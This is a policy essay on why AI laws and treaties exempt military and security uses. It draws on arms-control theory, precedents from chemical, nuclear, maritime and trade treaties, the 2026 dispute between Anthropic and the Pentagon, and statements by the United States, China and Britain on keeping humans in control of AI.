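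A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors need to go inside. States tolerate these inspections because such plants are isolated and reveal little about their armed forces. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, but by the late 1970s American officials feared that inspecting spacecraft would expose sensitive military and commercial technology. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

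Vaynman and Volpe think that military and civilian AI will probably look alike, since any sign of the intended use is hidden in the software, and that AI is becoming part of many other technologies. They conclude that agreements to limit military AI will face obstacles even if the major powers want them.

This forecast is less firm than the study's historical findings. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and the study deliberately left out technologies that only improve or support other weapons, which describes much military AI. Only five cases combine both features. One of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has no verification system. The theory also holds other influences constant, such as the balance of power between the parties.

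The placement is most convincing for general-purpose models. It is less convincing for software trained to recognise submarines by their sound, which has few civilian uses. An expert who examined that software would probably see what it was for. "AI" may therefore be too broad a category for one cell of the table.

The theory also only partly supports the exclusions in the four instruments, because it concerns agreements that limit weapons and need verification between rivals. The Framework Convention requires risk assessments, records and oversight by domestic bodies, and does not provide for foreign inspections. A government can have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out without having a comparable reason to exempt its agencies from domestic checks.

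An exclusion is also harder to police when other parties can't tell a military model from a civilian one, because they can't easily check whether a government has exempted the right one. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that agreements on indistinguishable technologies should govern behaviour whose effects others can observe, although parties could then respond only after the harm is done. The purpose tests in the AI Act and the Convention also govern behaviour, but a purpose is much harder to observe than an effect.

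### Commercial models in the American armed forces

Civilian and military AI have moved closer together since 2025. In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four also sell general-purpose models to the public.

Anthropic's relationship with the department then broke down because the company refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026, after months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

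American courts have reached conflicting conclusions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

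On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic's refusal, and accepted the concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

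The dispute gives some support to the view that purposes can be written down. Both sides understood which uses the restrictions ruled out but disagreed about who should decide. A contract can evidently separate permitted uses of a general-purpose model from forbidden ones, even when the model is capable of both.

Anthropic's restrictions ruled out two uses of AI within security work and allowed others, rather than separating civilian AI from security AI. A legal exclusion that treats all national-security work alike does not distinguish between these security uses. None of the four instruments would have legally bound the Pentagon to either restriction.

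The appeals court's reasoning may also discourage American suppliers from setting limits of their own. In its guidelines, by contrast, the European Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose systems to write terms that exclude uses banned by the AI Act and to build in safeguards where they can. But the bans don't apply to security customers, so a European intelligence service could ask for a version without those terms, and the AI Act would not require the supplier to refuse.

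### EU-funded military AI and civilian products

There is little evidence that military AI funded by the EU has moved into civilian use. Besliu examined two projects funded by the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for defence research and development. FaRADAI, which received €18 million, develops AI that can adapt to military settings with little data. EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million, automates the response to cyberattacks on military networks.

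Companies in both projects also do civilian work. Indra, the Spanish company that leads EU-GUARDIAN, markets its IndraMind product for defence operations and for modernising civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT, a German participant in FaRADAI, has developed mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. HENSOLDT told Besliu that it had not deployed the computers or the sensors for civilian purposes.

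These facts show that military technology could cross over, but they don't show that any has. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because no EU institution has the authority to track the AI these projects produce after the projects end. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that".

Examples of civilian AI being put to military use are easier to find. Besliu reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, has used face-recognition software from the company Corsight together with Google Photos, a consumer product, to help identify potential targets.

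Recital 24 brings dual-use systems under the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines illustrate the rule with face-recognition software offered to police and security agencies. Besliu also quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, who believes that the Act does not explicitly address such systems, which is not quite right. The more serious problem is finding out when a system has acquired another purpose.

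### Drawing the line with purpose and procurement records

Defenders of the exclusions can argue that governments routinely sort technology by purpose and leave records when they do. A ministry that buys software issues a tender, signs a contract and accepts a delivery. The AI Act uses similar evidence, defining a system's "intended purpose" by what the supplier specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that advertises a product to police forces therefore can't easily claim later that it was exclusively military.

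Some companies have a reason to keep this evidence. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software, advises suppliers who rely on Article 2(3) to keep a record showing that the use is exclusively military. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that armed forces already apply procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Gambula also pointed to shared European standards that each country's authorities could choose to adopt for EU-funded projects.

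The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) strengthens this argument, because a supplier gains nothing from the exclusion if it also sells the product to civilian customers. Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to need two versions, only one of which complies with the Act. They could instead sell the compliant version to everyone, since the guidelines confirm that security agencies may use a covered system for their own purposes. Companies would need a separate version only if an agency wanted something that compliance would prevent.

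The spread of general-purpose models may shrink the exclusion in practice for suppliers, because an agency that buys a standard commercial model benefits from the tests its developer had to carry out for civilian customers. This reverses part of the critics' concern, but it does not affect how the agency uses the model. The effect is also weaker when developers make special versions for governments.

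Records are less useful for telling civilian and security uses apart after the sale. A contract that describes a model as a document-analysis tool could cover anything from translating weather reports to searching the messages of opposition politicians. An analyst can switch from one to the other by typing a different question, without a new purchase. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to detect a forbidden use, although under the guidelines its checks should not become general monitoring of the customer. On a government's closed network, the supplier may be unable to see how the model is used.

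The records that would show a change of purpose are often classified, and the government that keeps them also decides what counts as national security. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubts that existing defence procedures are enough, because military AI keeps changing and would need continuing checks against the civilian rules. The civilian authorities have little enforcement experience. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026 that, a year after the AI Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

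Without publishing secrets, a government could require agencies to log each new category of use and every transfer of a system to another agency, and let a security-cleared inspector compare the log with the original contract. In the hypothetical example, this would probably reveal the handover to the border police, since someone would have to install the software and train the officers. It would reveal the daily list of names only if the inspector could also see what the intelligence service sent out.

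## Whether states would accept rules on their own programmes

A security-cleared inspector could follow an AI system from one agency to another without any foreigner seeing it, but governments might still refuse to promise such a check in a treaty. Older agreements offer some evidence about what they will accept. States have had to decide many times how a treaty should treat their armed forces, and they have not always chosen to exclude them completely.

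### Chemical weapons and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 binds military programmes directly. Article I forbids each party to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", with no exception for national security. Many toxic chemicals also have civilian uses, so the treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or the testing of gas masks, and in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system's purpose determines whether the law applies to it at all.

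Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors routinely visit declared sites. Any party can also request a "challenge inspection" of another party's territory, including military bases, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors enter only a few rooms, chosen at random.

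Managed access was a compromise. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then backed away from the idea as its own officials worried about what foreigners might see. Governments accepted the final version partly because many armed forces no longer thought chemical weapons were worth keeping.

By July 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and by 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection. The United States also passed a law in 1998 that lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security.

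The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can cover secret military work. It is weaker evidence that states would accept similar rules for AI, because their armed forces want more of it.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer match for a technology that states want to keep using. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use, and several governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military activity.

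A state that withdraws nuclear material from IAEA safeguards for military use must tell the agency about the activity, confirm that it will not use the material for explosives, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangements, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

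No state had used paragraph 14 by 2025, although Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s and Brazil and Australia have since discussed their plans with the agency. Critics fear that a state could use a submarine programme to hide material for a bomb. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also have no duty to open their weapons programmes to inspection.

### Warships and military emissions

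MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, excludes warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service. This is partly because no state may board or inspect another's warship on the high seas, and partly because pollution rules might interfere with operations. But under Article 3(3), each party must ensure that its exempt ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that do not impair their operations. Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a similar exemption and duty for rules protecting the marine environment in general.

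This duty is vague, and each government judges whether its own navy complies, but a domestic legislature can make it specific. In 1987 the US Congress required the navy to follow MARPOL's ban on dumping plastic at sea. The navy later fitted its surface ships with machines that compress plastic waste for storage, without foreign inspectors having to board the ships.

Excluded activities face weaker expectations under the AI Convention than under MARPOL. Article 3(2) of the AI Convention refers to an understanding that security activities comply with existing international law, while under MARPOL, warships should follow the treaty's own standards as far as they can. Article 3(4) of the AI Convention, on national defence, does not include even that understanding.

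The climate treaties exclude only some military emissions, though people often suppose they exclude more. At Kyoto in 1997, American defence officials did not want emission limits to restrict military operations. The parties agreed that national totals would exclude emissions from fuel for international flights and voyages and from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Fuel that an army burns on exercises at home still counts. The United States obtained these terms but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

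The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no military exemption, but each country sets its own target, and reporting rules let governments merge military figures with others to protect secrets. In 2022 Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that armed forces cause about 5.5 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, but gaps in reporting make any such estimate uncertain. States can therefore have a formal duty to include military activity and still disclose very little about it.

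### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, covers trade measures that governments take for security reasons, but lets governments depart from its rules in some circumstances. Article XXI permits action that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or arms supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". It also lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm those interests. The drafters wanted to allow real security measures without letting governments use security as a pretext for protecting their industries.

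For decades, governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a state's national-security claim. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first decided the question in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on the road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not examine its reasons, and the United States supported that position.

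The panel disagreed. It held that a panel decides for itself, on objective grounds, whether a war or emergency exists. It left the state to judge, for the most part, whether a measure is necessary, but the state must act in good faith, and the measure must be at least plausible as a response to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency and the transit restrictions had a plausible connection to it.

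A state can therefore submit to review and still keep wide discretion. But later cases show that review works only as long as powerful states accept rulings against them. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under Article XXI. The United States refused to remove the tariffs in response and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019.

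### What similar clauses would require for AI

Drafters could have borrowed from any of these treaties. The table applies each clause to a hypothetical AI treaty.

| Model | Rule for security AI | What a security agency would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Prohibitions bind armed forces as well as civilians | Admit foreign inspectors, after covering up unrelated secrets |
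| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | A state may withdraw a model from supervision for a permitted military use | Give notice of the withdrawal, and return the model to supervision if civilians use it again |
| MARPOL, Article 3(3) | Agencies follow the treaty as far as is reasonable and practicable | Test and document its systems under national supervision |
| Climate reporting | Security AI counts towards a national total | Supply figures that the government may merge with others |
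| GATT, Article XXI | Exceptions apply only in listed circumstances | Help the government show that the circumstances exist |

The MARPOL version would have been the easiest to add to the AI Convention. It requires no disclosure or foreign access, and the words "reasonable and practicable" would have let an intelligence service refuse to notify the people it was watching. Critics could fairly have called it weak, but it would have given national parliaments and auditors a standard to apply.

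These precedents show that the drafters had alternatives, but a clause that states accepted for ships or trade might have failed in talks on AI. Governments in the 1970s knew roughly what a warship did. Governments today know much less about what their own AI programmes will be able to do in five years, so they have a reason to avoid commitments now.

### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

The most developed explanation of why governments resist military limits is in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. They try to explain why two rivals rarely agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, even though arms races are expensive and both sides could usually gain from such an agreement.

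Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating only partly explains why states resist arms control. A state that intends to comply can prove it by letting the other side look, and inspectors with enough access would catch almost any violation. But they would also see other things. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack the base.

A workable deal must therefore meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to make cheating unattractive. The security requirement is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to abandon the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the rivals make no deal.

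Satellites and spies can sometimes detect violations well enough on their own, and then the second requirement doesn't apply. They must be better at this when the temptation to cheat is stronger. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the rival has none. In the model only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

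### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two rivals consider banning AI models built for cyberattack. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, for example by not discounting future benefits.

The deal is worth 10 points to each state. A state that cheated by secretly trying to build a banned model would lose 2 points by running the project and have a 20 percent chance of success within a year. Success would be worth 40 points, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6 points.

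The cheating state loses the 10 points from the deal if inspectors detect the project, or if the project succeeds and the rival notices the new capability. If *p* is the chance that inspectors detect an unfinished project, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*). This reaches 6 points when *p* is 50 percent, so inspectors must have at least that chance of detecting an unfinished project.

The inspecting state is also tempted to abandon the deal, but it will stay in as long as the secrets it learns are worth no more than the 10 points it would give up by leaving. It will learn more if the other state trains its models in the data centres where it also breaks codes and plans operations than if it trains them in separate ones.

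| Inspection | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Secrets exposed, separate sites | Secrets exposed, shared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 25% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared data centres | 75% | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 100% | 10 | 15 | 25 |

If satellites and spies are the only checks, a state has reason to cheat, because its expected gain of 6 is greater than its expected loss of 4. Visits to declared data centres deter cheating. A state with separate sites can accept these visits because they expose only 6 points' worth of secrets, less than the deal is worth to its rival. A state with shared sites must refuse them, even if it does not intend to cheat, because they would expose 14 points' worth of secrets and its rival would gain more by using those secrets than by keeping the deal. Neither state can accept a rule that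 allows visits anywhere at any time.

A sealed device that reported only whether a data centre had trained a banned model could make the deal acceptable to the state. With such a device, visits to a shared site might expose 6 points of secrets instead of 14. Nobody has yet shown that it would work reliably for AI, especially for a model that looks the same whatever its purpose.

### The historical evidence

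Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces where weapons might be hidden were also his homes. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was mainly protecting the regime, and that the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

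Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit air and land forces, partly because a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to bombers. Inspection could have helped, but Britain resisted it. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know about the shortages.

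The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections for medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, but succeeded in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The Americans dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

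This last detail complicates the theory because much of its evidence is what officials said about the danger of inspection, and officials have other reasons to keep outsiders away. An agency whose AI performs badly or breaks the law can describe the embarrassment as a security risk. Its government may not know the difference until someone independent inspects the AI.

### What the inspection argument leaves unexplained

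The argument fits any future treaty that limits military AI and lets rivals check compliance. Like Vaynman and Volpe's theory, it fits the existing exclusions much less well, because most of the duties that governments avoided, such as testing and record-keeping, were domestic and needed no foreign inspectors.

On Coe and Vaynman's logic, the less rivals would gain by breaking a promise, the weaker the monitoring they can tolerate. This counts against a possible defence of the exclusions, that a promise nobody can check is worthless between rivals. An army that secretly builds a banned weapon may gain a decisive advantage, but an intelligence service that skips a test for errors mostly saves time and may end up with worse software. The theory therefore suggests that governments could have accepted these duties, unless they believed that testing would seriously slow them down in a race.

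International reports are a partial exception. Coe and Vaynman note that even voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the state meant to hide. A count of the AI systems in an intelligence service might do so. This risk supports an exemption from publishing details, similar to the GATT's protection for sensitive information, but not from testing or domestic oversight.

The theory also concerns adversaries, but most of the governments that wrote the Framework Convention were allies, and several already share intelligence with each other. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations, although rivals could have read any report that became public.

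States may also reject limits for reasons unrelated to inspection. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) addresses why adversaries negotiate at all before addressing how to enforce an agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) identifies three aims that governments pursue through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state that expects to win an AI race may see no advantage in limits, even if it could verify them perfectly.

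A technology's civilian value is a further obstacle to limiting it, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves this out. The powers of the 1920s could have made military vehicles easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done too much harm to their economies. Similarly, a limit on all large AI training runs would remove the need to tell military models from civilian ones, but it would also stop companies from building models for hospitals and laboratories.

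None of this explains why governments refused modest domestic duties. They more likely refused because procedures cost money and delay projects, a written standard gives courts and legislators something to enforce, and an agency that accepts one duty may expect others to follow. Governments can have these reasons without having anything dangerous to hide.

### The American and Chinese accounts of November 2026

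During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The announcement does not define an incident or specify whether the channel covers accidents in military programmes. In a separate item that does not mention AI, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

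Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the understanding from the interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

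The broadest of these promises would require a person to take part whenever AI selected a target. The narrowest would allow software to choose every target once a president had ordered a campaign.

The Chinese account differs again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's position rather than as an agreement, and it does not mention military decisions. No written statement released after the talks contains the understanding Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

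The leaders also disagreed publicly about rules in general. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China and that this competition would not affect the military understanding.

An earlier exchange produced firmer wording, though the commitment was narrower than anything Bessent described. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and a Chinese government summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported at the time.

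According to the White House statement from Lima, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Bessent's account does not mention development. The phrase sets no test or limit, so neither state would have had to change a programme because of it. Xi's wording in 2026 could in principle cover development too, since a laboratory can lose control of a model while training it, but China has not presented this wording as a rule for its own laboratories.

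Bessent's version would be almost impossible to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person approved it. It might survive anyway, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to start a war and may not be very tempted to hand it to software. A rule on how states train and test military models would be more demanding, and neither government has reported discussing one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

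### The Manchester Compact

The British proposal is broader and less advanced. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of the House of Commons, that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

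Britain wants to turn the principle into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). All three measures could apply to a defence ministry's model as easily as to a company's, but the Compact has no agreed text yet, and governments still have to negotiate who would be required to carry them out.

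The G20 is a promising forum because its members include the United States, China, Russia and India, but it works by consensus and its declarations do not create legal duties. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both would probably be more willing to support a text about companies than one that covered their own armed forces, so the search for members could narrow the scope, as it did in the Framework Convention.

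Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain could apply the Compact's measures to its own programmes without waiting for the agreement or the law. Ministers could order the armed forces and intelligence services to follow these measures as far as is reasonable and practicable, and give a security-cleared body access to the results. Britain would then have a working example to show other G20 governments when they discussed whether the Compact should cover states.

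Incident reporting would be the easiest duty to place on states first. The September agreement between the United States and China already provides a channel for it, and a government can warn others that a model has escaped control without revealing what the model was for. The text would have to expressly cover incidents in state laboratories. Otherwise, each government could treat an accident in a classified programme as a national-security matter and tell nobody.
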